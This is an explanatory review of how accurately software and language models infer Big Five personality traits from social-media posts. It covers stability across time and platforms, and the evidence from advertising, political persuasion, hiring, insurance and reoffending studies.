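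Most people score near the middle of a personality scale, so a model with an error of 15% may do little better than guessing the mean for everyone. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5 with a standard deviation of .8, guessing the mean for every user would give an average error of .64 points, or 16% of the four-point range. A perfectly calibrated model with a correlation of .38 would have an average error of about 15%. If Golbeck's percentages are also shares of the scale, the service's error ranged from about the same as that of guessing the mean to nearly twice as large.

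In the largest sample, of 8,569 Facebook users, the scores still correlated with self-reports at .18 to .24, according to Marengo and Montag. The service therefore ranked people slightly better than chance, even though its scores were often too high or too low. Golbeck suggests that differences between groups may still be detectable despite such errors, and that this may be enough for many uses.

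The two meta-analyses report conflicting results for the smallest sample, which had 69 people. Marengo and Montag list negative correlations for four of the five traits, including -.35 for openness, which would mean that people whom the service rated as more open tended to describe themselves as less open. Moreno and colleagues list the openness correlation as positive .35. One of the meta-analyses must be wrong, and if it is Moreno and colleagues', its averages are slightly too high.

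### Why weak scores can still work for thousands

Marengo and Montag conclude that predictions from Facebook data are not accurate enough to assess individuals but may be useful for groups. This is because averaging over many people cancels out random errors.

Suppose extraversion correlates with life satisfaction at .20, and a researcher has only inferred scores with an accuracy of .38. If the software's errors are unrelated to life satisfaction, the observed correlation will be .20 × .38, or about .08. In a sample of 100 people, that is smaller than the margin of error, which is about .20 either way. In a sample of 10,000, the margin is .02, so the correlation is easy to detect. The researcher needs about seven times as many people as with the questionnaire (1 ÷ .38²), but on social media extra people cost almost nothing.

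A larger sample does not reduce errors that all run in the same direction. If a model gives older writers higher conscientiousness scores because of their vocabulary, a study of a million people using those scores will produce a precise but biased estimate of how conscientiousness relates to anything older people do more often.

Advertisers can also tolerate many individual mistakes. If a campaign aims to reach the most extraverted 250,000 of one million users, showing the advertisement to 250,000 users at random will reach about 62,500 of them. Letting software pick the 250,000 will reach about 105,000. The other 145,000 users it picks will see an advertisement meant for someone else, but each of those mistakes costs a fraction of a penny. Provided that extraverts do respond better to the advertisement, the targeted campaign will do better than the random one.

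Suppose an employer uses the same software to turn away the quarter of applicants with the lowest inferred conscientiousness. Of every 100 people rejected, about 42 belong in the bottom quarter. About 30 would describe themselves as more conscientious than average, and 11 of those belong in the top quarter. The employer may still gain a little, since the average conscientiousness of the remaining applicants rises by about .16 standard deviations. But each rejected applicant loses the job because of a single error-prone score, and probably never learns why.

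The advertiser and the employer in these examples have equally good software, but how accurate a score needs to be depends on who a mistake harms and how much.

### Are computers better judges than people?

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a computer model's personality judgments with those of Facebook friends, using a sample of 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item questionnaire. The model's scores correlated with self-reports at .56, and the friends' ratings at .49. Stanford News reported in *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* that the computer had done better than most friends and family.

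The model used Facebook Likes rather than text, so the result does not show that software can judge personality from someone's posts better than a friend can. The .56 correlation is also hard to compare with the text results. Marengo and Montag list lower correlations for the same study, from .38 for agreeableness to .51 for openness, averaging .43. A correction for unreliability might explain the difference.

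Even at face value, the model's advantage is modest. By the formula for pairs, a correlation of .49 puts the right person first 66% of the time, and one of .56 does so 69% of the time, so both the model and the human judges get about a third of pairs wrong. The model was also helped by training on self-reports. When Park and colleagues made a similar comparison with text, their model's lead over friends was not statistically significant.

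Youyou and colleagues also found that the computer's scores predicted substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' ratings did, and for some outcomes better than the self-reports. However, some of this predictive power may have little to do with personality, because a person who likes a politician's page has already revealed a political attitude.

Hinds and Joinson, by contrast, found higher average accuracy for humans than for computers. Across 24,124 people in 30 samples, human judgments correlated with self-reports at .38 for neuroticism and up to .57 for openness, compared with .30 for computers. The human and computer figures come from different studies with different people and material, so they do not prove that humans are better judges. They suggest, however, that the typical published model is much less accurate than the one that made headlines.

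A recruiter who looks up an applicant is more like a stranger than a friend. Tskhay and Rule (2014), in *Perceptions of personality in text-based media and OSN*, pooled studies in which 1,268 judges rated 3,599 strangers from their writing or social-network profiles. The table compares these results, converted to ordinary correlations, with Moreno and colleagues' averages for software.

| Trait | Strangers, from writing | Strangers, from profiles | Software, from writing |
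|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .07 | .19 | .30 |
| Conscientiousness | .11 | .18 | .27 |
| Extraversion | .32 | .40 | .27 |
| Agreeableness | .03 | .21 | .26 |
| Neuroticism | .07 | .11 | .26 |

Strangers can recognise an extravert about as well as software can. They do worse on the other four traits, and their judgments of neuroticism were not reliably better than chance from either profiles or writing. Strangers seem to judge personality more accurately from profiles than from writing, perhaps because profiles include photographs, but Tskhay and Rule found no statistically significant difference between the two. Neuroscience News reports that in a Cornell University study of Facebook status updates, readers judged the writers more accurately from updates with multimedia than from text alone.

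The strangers also tended to make the same mistakes. When they rated agreeableness from writing, their ratings correlated with each other at about .25 but had almost no relation to how agreeable the writers said they were.

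## Do the scores hold across time, models, platforms and groups?

Computer programs can share mistakes just as strangers do, so it helps to keep four questions apart:

- Does a model give the same posts the same score twice?
- Do different models agree?
- Does a person's score last from one year to the next?
- Does the method work on other platforms, in other languages and for other groups?

Scores can be repeatable, similar across models and fairly stable for years, and still be inaccurate.

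### Two years of Italian Facebook posts

In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni examined repeatability, agreement between models and stability over time in the same people. In 2018 they recruited 1,214 Italian Facebook users, mostly women and mostly aged 18 to 25. They collected two years of each person's activity, averaging 59 entries in the first year and 35 in the second. At the end of that period, the users answered a questionnaire with two questions per trait.

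The researchers gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o one year of a person's entries at a time, along with adjectives describing each trait, and asked for scores from 1 to 7. They made every request ten times.

| Trait | One GPT-4o run with another | Gemini with GPT-4o | One year with the next | Scores with self-reports | The same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .85 | .79 | .60 | .20 | .31 |
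| Conscientiousness | .70 | .64 | .44 | .17 | .23 |
| Extraversion | .84 | .83 | .57 | .23 | .27 |
| Agreeableness | .89 | .76 | .51 | .14 | .24 |
| Neuroticism | .77 | .58 | .46 | .13 | .18 |

The figures for single GPT-4o runs come from the later year. The other columns average ten runs and adjust for sex and age. The last column also corrects for the unreliability of the short questionnaire.

Gemini repeated itself more closely than GPT-4o, with agreement between single runs of .90 to .98. Averaging removes most of the remaining randomness. If single runs agree at r, the reliability of an average of k runs is

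k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For GPT-4o's conscientiousness scores, ten runs at .70 give 7 ÷ 7.3, or .96, which matches the study's result.

High repeatability did not make the scores accurate. Gemini's agreeableness scores were its most repeatable, at .98 in the later year, but their correlation with self-reports was only .14. The interview study by Zhu, Jin and Coifman showed the same pattern.

The two models' agreement with each other is weak evidence of accuracy because they may share the same mistaken associations. Both rated the Italian users as less agreeable, less conscientious and more extraverted than the users rated themselves.

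Instability over time only partly explains why the scores correlate weakly with self-reports. By the formula above, the average of two years' scores that correlate at .46 has a reliability of .63. Correcting for that as well would raise the correlation for neuroticism from .18 to about .23, and for openness, the highest of the five, from .31 to .36. Most of the gap must come from errors that recur from year to year, or from traits that people's posts do not reveal.

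Marengo, Montag and Settanni also compared the models' errors with those of random guesses between 1 and 7, which are very easy to beat. By this measure, the scores explain 72% of the variance in openness, which looks far better than a correlation of .20, but giving every user a 4 would reach at least 56%. For conscientiousness, the models reached 17%, while giving everyone a 4 would have reached at least 48%.

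### Does a person's score last?

The correlations of .44 to .60 between years are lower than the roughly .70 that Park and colleagues found between neighbouring six-month periods. The Italian users' periods were longer and many of these users posted little, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. Averages of ten runs were almost perfectly repeatable, so the models' randomness cannot be the main reason the scores changed between years, and the posts themselves must have differed.

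Posts from the year before the questionnaire predicted the answers no better than posts from the year before that. For extraversion, the correlations were .19 for the later year and .21 for the earlier one, and for openness, .18 and .19. This suggests that the models detected something fairly lasting, although the earlier year also had more entries.

### Moods and settings

A post reflects more than its author's personality. A calm student may write a panicky message the night before an exam. Psychologists call such a passing condition a *state*, as opposed to a lasting trait. The setting matters too, since people bring different problems to a forum about depression and one about pensions. A simple way to write this is

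score for one post = trait + state + error

where "state" includes the effect of the setting. If most of the variation comes from the trait, a few posts are enough to describe someone. If most of it comes from the other two terms, a few posts may mislead badly.

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, estimated the Big Five and 21 other characteristics from individual Reddit posts. They used three posts by each of 1,667 users, with each user's posts drawn from three different forums. Differences between users accounted for about 26% of the variation, and differences between posts by the same user for 74%. They conclude that context shapes what people express two to three times as much as stable differences between people do.

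The 74% figure calls for a lot of caution. GPT-4o, not the users, answered the questionnaires, responding as if it were the author of each post. It answered once from the output of a word-counting program and once from patterns it had extracted itself, and the two sets of scores for the same characteristic correlated at only .06 on average. The calculation cannot separate state from error, so much of the 74% could be error.

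Even the 26% attributed to differences between people may be mostly noise. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that sampling error in each user's average inflates this figure. If every score were random, with a variance of 1, averages of three posts would still differ between users, with a variance of 1/3. Without a correction, the share attributed to differences between people would be 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1), or 25%. The researchers also sorted the posts into six psychological types and found that 95% of users had posts in at least two. Sorting posts at random into six equal groups would give 97%.

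Harry and colleagues cite research by the psychologist William Fleeson on how people express the Big Five from one occasion to the next, in which differences between people typically made up 20% to 40% of the variation. The Reddit scores also varied with the setting in the expected direction. For example, posts in a forum for people with suicidal thoughts scored higher on neuroticism than posts in a general forum. Scores based only on posts from the first forum may therefore reflect a crisis rather than a person's usual personality.

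Some temporary patterns in people's language may reflect inexperience with a platform rather than mood. Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2018), in *Latent human traits in the language of social media*, looked for lasting differences in the language of 49,139 American Facebook users without starting from the Big Five. Four of the five dimensions they extracted were fairly stable over time. The fifth involved words such as "paste" and "repost", and they think it reflected being new to Facebook.

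### How much text is enough?

The formula for repeated runs also applies to posts. If differences between people make up 26% of the variation in single-post scores, an average over three posts has a reliability of .51, and an average over 20 has a reliability of .88. If the true share is only 5%, the reliability is .51 with 20 posts and .84 with 100. The formula assumes that each post is an independent sample of the person's life. Twenty posts from the week of a divorce all reflect the same temporary state, and averaging them will not remove its effect.

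Many researchers require at least 1,000 words per person, as Kulkarni and colleagues did. For Twitter, Di Cursi and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Haber in which scores became much steadier as the number of tweets rose from about 20 to 100, then levelled off more gradually around 200. These thresholds are based on how much the scores fluctuate, not on how accurate they are.

More text improves accuracy only if it contains relevant information the model can use. Plank and Hovy (2015), in *Personality Traits on Twitter*, trained models on tweets by 1,500 people who had posted their Myers-Briggs types. With up to 2,000 tweets per person, the models distinguished introverts from extraverts with 72.5% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for calling everyone an introvert. They beat that baseline with as few as 100 tweets and kept improving as the number grew. For "thinking" versus "feeling" types, accuracy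 levelled off after about 500 tweets. For the other two Myers-Briggs distinctions, the models never beat the baseline, even with all the tweets.

Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 steadily longer portions of six Facebook users' posts and had it answer a questionnaire as each user would. Its errors shrank for some users and traits, grew for others and often barely changed. Six people are too few to estimate the average benefit of extra text, but the results suggest that a longer history does not always give a better score. One of the smaller models tested, Gemma, stopped giving valid answers when the text exceeded about 3,500 words.

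### From one platform to another

The same people use different platforms for different purposes. *Facebook versus Twitter* (Jaidka, Guntuku and Ungar, 2018) compared the same users' posts on the two sites. The users disclosed more about their families, personal concerns and emotions on Facebook, and wrote more about their needs, drives and ambitions on Twitter.

Jaidka and colleagues found that models trained on Facebook posts predicted age, gender, stress and empathy more accurately than models trained on tweets. The difference disappeared when they used equal amounts of text, so Facebook's advantage came at least partly from having more words per person. This is only indirect evidence about the Big Five, which the study did not test.

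Equal accuracy on two platforms does not make a model portable between them. Suppose a model has learned from Facebook that agreeable people often mention their relatives. If a woman writes about her family on Facebook but mostly about her career on Twitter, the model may give her a lower agreeableness score on Twitter. If everyone's score drops by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but the scores are too low. If only some people change their habits between platforms, the ranking becomes less accurate too.

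General-purpose language models don't need to be trained on text from one platform, but their accuracy still seems to depend on the kind of text, as GPT-4o's results on essays and tweets suggest. But the essays and tweets came from different people, who had answered different questionnaires. A cleaner test would score the same people's posts from two platforms and compare both sets of scores with their results on one good questionnaire.

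### Other languages and other groups

A model built on English word counts cannot score Italian posts, because its weights are for English words. A language model can read both languages, but the Italian results are not enough to tell how much accuracy it loses in Italian, if any. The uncorrected Italian correlations of .13 to .23 are lower than the .26 to .33 that GPT-4 reached on English Facebook updates, but any of three differences could explain the gap. The English-speaking users had answered 20 questions per trait instead of two, each had supplied 200 updates, and the Italian figures exclude any accuracy that came from guessing the writer's age or sex.

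Models trained on English-language text could also confuse nationality with personality. Kulkarni and colleagues removed everyone who said they were not from the United States, yet when they adjusted for age and gender, one of their five dimensions still captured words typical of Indian users, including "india" and "world-cup". If the few Indian users in a Big Five model's training data happened to be unusually conscientious, the model might give higher conscientiousness scores to people who mention the World Cup.

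Accuracy in one group is a poor guide to accuracy in another. Peters and Matz, for example, found larger errors for men. The Italian sample provides little evidence about older people, since only 50 of its 1,214 members were over 35 and the researchers did not report accuracy by age or sex.

The scores can also fail for people with unusual personalities. In Di Cursi and colleagues' sample of 125 Facebook users, GPT-4's openness scores were off by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale for the least open quarter, compared with about 0.2 for the most open quarter. The average error hides this difference because the sample was unusually open, so high scores were about right for most people in it.

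### Posts written or polished with AI

Almost all the accuracy figures for social media come from posts written before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Many people now ask a language model to improve their writing or to write the text from a short instruction. There is little direct evidence on how this affects personality scores, and the most relevant experiments used student essays instead of posts.

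In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 2,348 essays by students who had completed a Big Five questionnaire. The prompts were neutral, such as a request to rephrase the text. Classifiers trained on the original essays then predicted whether each author was high or low on each trait. Their average F1 score was .658 on the originals and .602 on the rewritten versions, compared with .514 for random guessing. Rewriting removed nearly two fifths of the classifiers' advantage over chance.

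The loss was partly systematic. Rewriting made the models more likely to classify authors as high in openness and agreeableness and low in extraversion, with the largest shift for extraversion. Some word cues also disappeared. Long words were related to openness in the original essays but not in the rewritten ones, perhaps because the language models added long words to everyone's essays. The link between swearing and low conscientiousness remained.

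*Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study that used the same essays, includes an example that helps explain why some of the signal remains after rewriting. A student wrote "I feel a little relieved and tired though", and a language model told to fix the grammar produced "I feel a mixture of relief and fatigue", which changed the student's voice but kept the feeling. *Secret Keepers* found only slight losses in accuracy, few of them statistically significant. The later study pooled results from many classifiers, which makes a small average loss easier to detect.

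Style is much more fragile than content. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) found that software correctly identified which of 50 bloggers had written a post 81.5% of the time with the original posts, but only 15% of the time after a small language model had rewritten them for clarity and professionalism. Correcting only grammar and spelling reduced accuracy far less. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice did not prevent most of the loss. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that three language models changed personal narratives in the same direction on all 13 markers of style it examined, for instance by replacing contractions with full forms.

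These two studies suggest which scores polishing is most likely to hurt, although neither measured personality. Polishing should affect a model less if it relies on what people write about rather than how they write. In Harbison and Goel's masking test, hiding the subject matter hurt conscientiousness scores much more than agreeableness scores. Polishing might therefore hurt agreeableness scores more, though none of these studies tested this.

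Retraining on AI-polished text might recover some of the lost accuracy, because the models in the essay experiment were trained only on the originals. People who use AI for only some of their posts would be harder to handle. If the shift in the essays also occurs on social media, someone who starts polishing their posts with AI will look more introverted from then on, even though their personality hasn't changed.

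## What have inferred profiles been used for, and did they work?

Most of the evidence on whether trait profiles work comes from advertisements and political messages, because advertisers can tolerate many wrong scores. Much of it applies only indirectly to profiles inferred from posts, because the experimenters usually measured traits with a questionnaire or inferred them from Facebook Likes.

### Facebook ads matched by a single Like

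The best-known test, *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), used Facebook Likes to target three advertising campaigns that together reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers select users by their Likes but not by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to calculate the average trait scores of the people who had liked each thing, then picked ten Likes from each end of the scale. "Stargate" and "Computers" stood for introversion, "Making People Laugh" for extraversion, "Philosophy" for high openness and "Farm Town" for low openness. A single Like was enough to put someone in a group, and the researchers did not analyse any posts.

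| Campaign | People reached | Comparison | Odds of a click | Odds of a purchase or installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, extraversion | 3,129,993 | Matched against mismatched ads | No difference | 1.54 times as high |
| Crossword app, openness | 84,176 | Matched against mismatched ads | 1.38 times as high | 1.31 times as high |
| Puzzle game, introverted audience | 534,250 | Tailored ad against the company's usual one | 1.30 times as high | 1.15 times as high |

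The beauty campaign showed women ads written for extraverts or for introverts. Ads that matched a woman's personality led to about 15 purchases per 100,000 women reached and mismatched ads to about 10, which is one extra sale for every 19,000 women. The gain was still worthwhile for the retailer, because its advertising cost per sale was about £8 with matched ads and between £10 and £16 with mismatched ones. Most of the gain came from introverted women. Of two almost equal-sized groups of them, the one shown introvert ads made 121 purchases and the one shown extravert ads made 62. Among extraverted women, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

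In the crossword campaign, only people low in openness installed the app more often after a matched ad (0.96%) than after a mismatched one (0.41%). People high in openness installed it slightly less often after a matched ad, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The puzzle-game campaign targeted fans of similar games, who were introverted on average, so the researchers replaced the company's "Ready? FIRE!" with a gentler line about winding down after a hard day. Because the campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, the gentler line may just have been a better advertisement regardless of personality. The researchers report additional evidence that this was not the whole explanation.

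Matz and colleagues call their results a conservative estimate, since a full history of Likes would describe each person better than one Like. But they chose the most extreme Likes they could find. An advertiser who wants to reach everyone, including the many people near the middle of the scale, may gain less.

### Did Facebook's delivery system spoil the comparison?

In a randomised experiment, chance determines who sees which ad. On Facebook, the advertiser chooses an audience, but the platform selects who within it sees the ad, favouring people it predicts will respond. Eckles and colleagues argued in 2018 that this undermines the 2017 results. Suppose the platform shows the quiet beauty ad mainly to introverted women who often shop online, and the lively ad mainly to introverted women who like nightlife. The quiet ad would then sell more, even if its wording had no effect.

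*Reply to Eckles et al* agrees that such algorithms can threaten field studies, but considers them unlikely to account for the pattern of results here. The design of the beauty campaign gives this view some support. If the platform had simply found better customers for the quiet ad, that ad should have sold more in both audiences, but it sold more only among introverts. To explain the results, the platform would have had to find better customers for a different ad in each audience, which is possible because it can learn separately who responds to each ad in each audience.

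The reach of the crossword ads suggests uneven delivery. Among people low in openness, the matched ad reached 18,210 users and the mismatched ad 8,926. Differences in budget or price could explain this gap, but assigning each user to an ad at random with equal odds would not produce it.

Platforms' A/B tests, which compare ads, do not remove the problem. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that platforms still show different ads to different users depending on the ads' content, so researchers cannot separate the effect of an ad from the effect of who saw it. In another exchange, Sharp and colleagues argued that the 2017 findings count against psychological targeting, and the researchers rejected that reading in *Reply to Sharp et al* (2018). The campaigns make it plausible that matching increases sales a little, but they cannot establish how much of the increase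 it caused.

### Ads that a language model writes for one trait

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3 and ChatGPT to write ads for different personalities, which advertisers once had to pay people to do. They ran seven experiments with 1,788 people. The prompts were minimal, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic." Participants chose between ads written for the high and low ends of each trait, then filled in a 30-item questionnaire. The experiments therefore tested tailoring with good trait scores, not inference from text.

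The table shows how many standard deviations people's preference moved towards the matching ad for each standard deviation on the trait, controlling for their other traits. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Trait | iPhone ads, 120 people | iPhone ads, 471 people | Nike ads, 192 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .36 | .16 | .19 |
| Conscientiousness | .29 | .20 | .08* |
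| Extraversion | .40 | .29 | .19 |
| Agreeableness | -.17* | .00* | .00* |

The researchers left out neuroticism because they expected ads written for calm people to appeal to everyone. For the other traits, the larger sample showed smaller effects than the first, as often happens when researchers repeat a small study. Telling participants that an AI had written the ads, or that it had aimed them at particular personalities, did not detectably change the results.

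When people choose between two opposite ads, they may prefer the matching one mostly because they dislike the other. In a harder test, 320 people each saw only one iPhone ad. They still rated a matching ad as more effective (.25) but were not clearly willing to pay more for the phone (.04). In an earlier experiment where each person saw four ads, people were willing to pay $33 more for the phone in the extraverted ad for each standard deviation of extraversion.

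The last experiment came closest to what an advertiser would do. The researchers invited back 297 people whose questionnaire scores they already had, picked the most extreme of three traits for each person, and had ChatGPT write ads tailored to that trait as well as generic ones for comparison. People who first saw a personalised ad for a weekend in Rome were willing to spend $117 more on the trip than those who first saw a generic ad, though the confidence interval only just excluded zero. For Nike sneakers, no difference was statistically significant, perhaps because a shoe gives a copywriter less material than a trip does.

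Across all the experiments, 20 of 33 effects were statistically significant. Matz and colleagues also tried giving ChatGPT a person's whole profile, but it tended to write one sentence for openness, one for extraversion and one for conscientiousness. They therefore used a single trait.

Inferred scores would weaken these effects. With the accuracy of Park and colleagues' model (.38), the $33 would shrink to about $13. An advertiser who skips everyone with scores near the middle would misjudge fewer people but also reach fewer.

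### Political messages for open and less open readers

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, did use software to infer personality from text, but the text was the advertisement. Their model estimated how strongly the wording of each ad would appeal to people high in openness. The readers' own openness came from a 12-item questionnaire. For every reader and ad, the researchers calculated

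mismatch = |reader's openness − ad's openness|

with both values in standard deviations. A reader one standard deviation above average who sees an ad half a standard deviation below average has a mismatch of 1.5.

In two studies with ten real political ads from Facebook, each extra standard deviation of mismatch between ad and reader lowered the persuasiveness rating by .07 or .08 points on a five-point scale. The researchers then had language models rewrite ads in two versions, for readers high and low in openness. The effect was .01 with GPT-3, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and .03 with ChatGPT. So a reader two standard deviations away from a ChatGPT ad would rate it only about .06 points lower than a reader who matched it.

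Simchon and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are small, but argue that they add up. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade about 2,500 more people out of every 100,000, meaning that those people's ratings of the ad would rise above the middle of the scale. This is not an estimate of votes gained, since people can find an ad persuasive without changing their vote. The researchers defend such ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which the ratings correlated with attitudes or intentions at .41. They also think that Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that sold personality-based campaigning, most likely exaggerated its early claims.

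Warnings do not seem to help much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a follow-up experiment with the same kind of openness-matched ads. But Simchon and colleagues cite research in which ads became much less effective once people learned that the advertiser had used practices they found unacceptable, such as inferring information about them without consent. People may care less about whether a message is tailored than about how the sender got information about them.

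### Is a tailored message better than a good generic one?

Comparing matched ads with mismatched ones overstates the benefit of matching, because a campaign that does not tailor its messages will usually send everyone the best message it has. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared tailored messages with a generic one in an experiment with 8,587 Americans. Participants reported ten facts about themselves, such as age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. GPT-4 was randomly given some of these facts, incorrect facts, or no facts, in which case it wrote the most persuasive message it could. A control group read nothing.

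On average, correctly tailored messages raised support by 4.8 percentage points and generic ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages tailored to the wrong facts raised it by 3.1 points. On two issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, correctly tailored messages did significantly worse than generic ones. Giving the model nine facts instead of one did not make its messages more persuasive.

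Hackenburg and Margetts offer three possible explanations. The strongest arguments may be the ones that appeal to nearly everyone. GPT-4's messages may have misrepresented what particular groups believe. Or the messages may have matched the average view of a group, such as older Democrats, but missed how individual members differ from it.

The experiment did not include personality, and a preference for novelty might be easier to appeal to than an age group. Teeny and Matz warned against reading the results as proof that AI cannot improve personalised persuasion. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed and said they had never drawn that conclusion.

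Other experiments have not shown a clear advantage for tailoring either. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, messages written by a language model moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but customised messages were not demonstrably more persuasive than a single generic one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Personalisation had a smaller effect than either. The most effective methods led the models to give more information, but also made their claims less accurate.

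Results for charitable appeals are more mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of two studies, and appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. This is a particular problem for inferred scores, because software that reads posts fairly often classifies strong introverts as extraverts, which questionnaires seldom do. Each such error may make an appeal less effective than a generic one.

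Persuasion may work differently in conversations than in single messages. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. It also cites experiments that varied the emotional tone and expressed personality of a chatbot asking for donations. These changes affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently affect whether they donated.

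Few researchers have tested personalisation by language models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly did so among those it reviewed. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues had 400 people compare ads by a language model with ads by human experts, both written for people high in openness or neuroticism. Readers with the matching trait chose the model's ads 51.1% of the time, about as often as the human ads. Because both sets of ads were matched to personality, this comparison did not test whether matching helps. In a second study, with 800 people, the ads used appeals meant for everyone, such as authority or scarcity, and readers chose the model's ads 59.1% of the time. The model therefore had an advantage over human writers only when the ads were not tailored, though the two studies differed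 in other ways too.

Even fewer studies have matched people by traits that software inferred and then measured the result. Meguellati and colleagues mention two that come close. Chen and colleagues used derived traits to target ads on social media, and Shumanov and colleagues inferred consumers' traits from contextual information. Both reported that the approach worked. Neither the generic-message experiments nor the questionnaire studies can show how often matching would work with the error-prone scores inferred from posts.

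### Hiring

Employers are interested in inferred scores because job applicants have good reason to flatter themselves on a questionnaire, whereas posts written for friends years earlier might be more candid. Ock and An (2021) report in *Machine Learning Approach to Personality Assessment and Its Application to Personnel Selection* that organisations around the world were rapidly adopting such tools, while evidence of their validity and fairness lagged behind. Posts may also become less candid once applicants know that employers score them, since applicants can edit their accounts as they would a CV.

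Ock and An cite a meta-analysis by Tay and colleagues in which scores from social-media text correlated with self-reports at .21 to .29, depending on the trait and the method. Employers, however, want to predict job performance. If self-reported conscientiousness correlates with performance at .20, an inferred score that correlates with the self-report at .27 will correlate with performance at only about .05, unless the posts contain other information about performance. An employer choosing between two applicants would then pick the better worker about 56% of the time using self-reports and about 52% of the time using inferred scores.

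Before anyone relies on these tools, Ock and An ask for evidence on whether different algorithms agree, whether a person gets the same score later, and whether the scores predict equally well for different demographic groups.

Rhea and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction in AI Hiring*, audited two commercial products, Humantic AI and Crystal, which predict job candidates' personalities from documents such as résumés and LinkedIn profiles. Neither product's scores were stable when the auditors changed things unrelated to personality. Crystal often scored the same résumé differently as a PDF than as plain text. A candidate's résumé and LinkedIn profile could also produce different personality scores. Humantic AI created persistent and often incorrect links between data about candidates, so information from one document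 could affect the score for another.

The auditors concluded that neither product was a valid testing instrument. They could judge this without knowing anyone's true personality, because if a candidate is scored as cautious from a PDF résumé and bold from the same résumé in plain text, at least one of the scores is wrong. The audit covered only two products and tested professional documents rather than everyday posts. An employer who bought either product would have been unlikely to notice the problem, since few recruiters submit the same résumé twice in different formats.

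### Car insurance

In November 2016, the British insurer Admiral announced that it would use Facebook posts and Likes to help set car insurance prices for first-time drivers. Young drivers have no driving record, so insurers charge nearly all of them high premiums. The Guardian reported that Admiral would look for signs of a careful personality. Short, concrete sentences, lists, and arrangements to meet at a set time and place would count in a driver's favour. Frequent exclamation marks, or using "always" and "never" instead of "maybe", would suggest overconfidence. Drivers had to opt in, and the result could lower their premium but not raise it.

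Facebook blocked the plan just before launch because its rules barred companies from using its data to decide who was eligible for a service. Admiral went ahead with the insurance product without the Facebook data, so the episode produced no evidence on whether careful drivers post differently from careless ones.

The discount-only design could still raise prices for other drivers, including people who never use Facebook. If enough careful drivers opt in and pay less, an insurer that wants to keep the same income has to charge everyone else more. The cues would also be easy to fake, since a 17-year-old who wanted the discount could stop using exclamation marks or have a chatbot remove them.

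### Predicting who will reoffend

*Social Media as a tool to contribute to evaluation practices* (Anlagan, 2019), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, proposed that the Dutch justice system use social-media data when estimating whether someone will reoffend. Dutch officials already assess this risk with an instrument called RISc, which the thesis describes as costly, laborious and poor at prediction. Their assessments affect decisions such as parole and treatment. Anlagan argues that human assessors are prone to errors such as the halo effect, in which one attractive quality influences their view of the whole person, and that software would avoid these errors.

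The evidence for the proposal is a meta-analysis of 11 studies, in which social-media data predicted the Big Five with correlations from .26 for agreeableness to .36 for extraversion. Anlagan concludes that the method would make assessments cheaper, more accurate and free of cognitive bias. The meta-analysis can't support this, because it tested predictions of traits, not crimes. Using inferred traits to predict crimes weakens the prediction further, as it does in hiring.

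The thesis also reports figures as high as .92. These are shares of the variation between the 11 studies' results that a feature of the studies, such as whether they used data on people's online activity, could explain. The .92 does not mean that 92% of the variation in openness between people can be predicted.

The claim about bias is doubtful as well. A model doesn't form a first impression from a defendant's face, but it can make its own systematic errors, as GPT-4 did when it exaggerated the difference in agreeableness between men and women. A prisoner with little or no access to social media would also have to be judged on old posts, possibly from around the time of the crime. Anlagan notes that the Dutch justice department had not yet adopted this use of personal data, and the thesis is a proposal for how it might begin.

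### Research, health and self-knowledge

Inferred scores have been most useful where nobody acts on an individual score. Psychologists have used posts by tens of thousands of people to find patterns that no questionnaire would have covered, such as the link Schwartz and colleagues found between emotional stability and mentions of sports teams. In this research, a wrong score doesn't harm the volunteer, and other researchers can test the findings with better methods.

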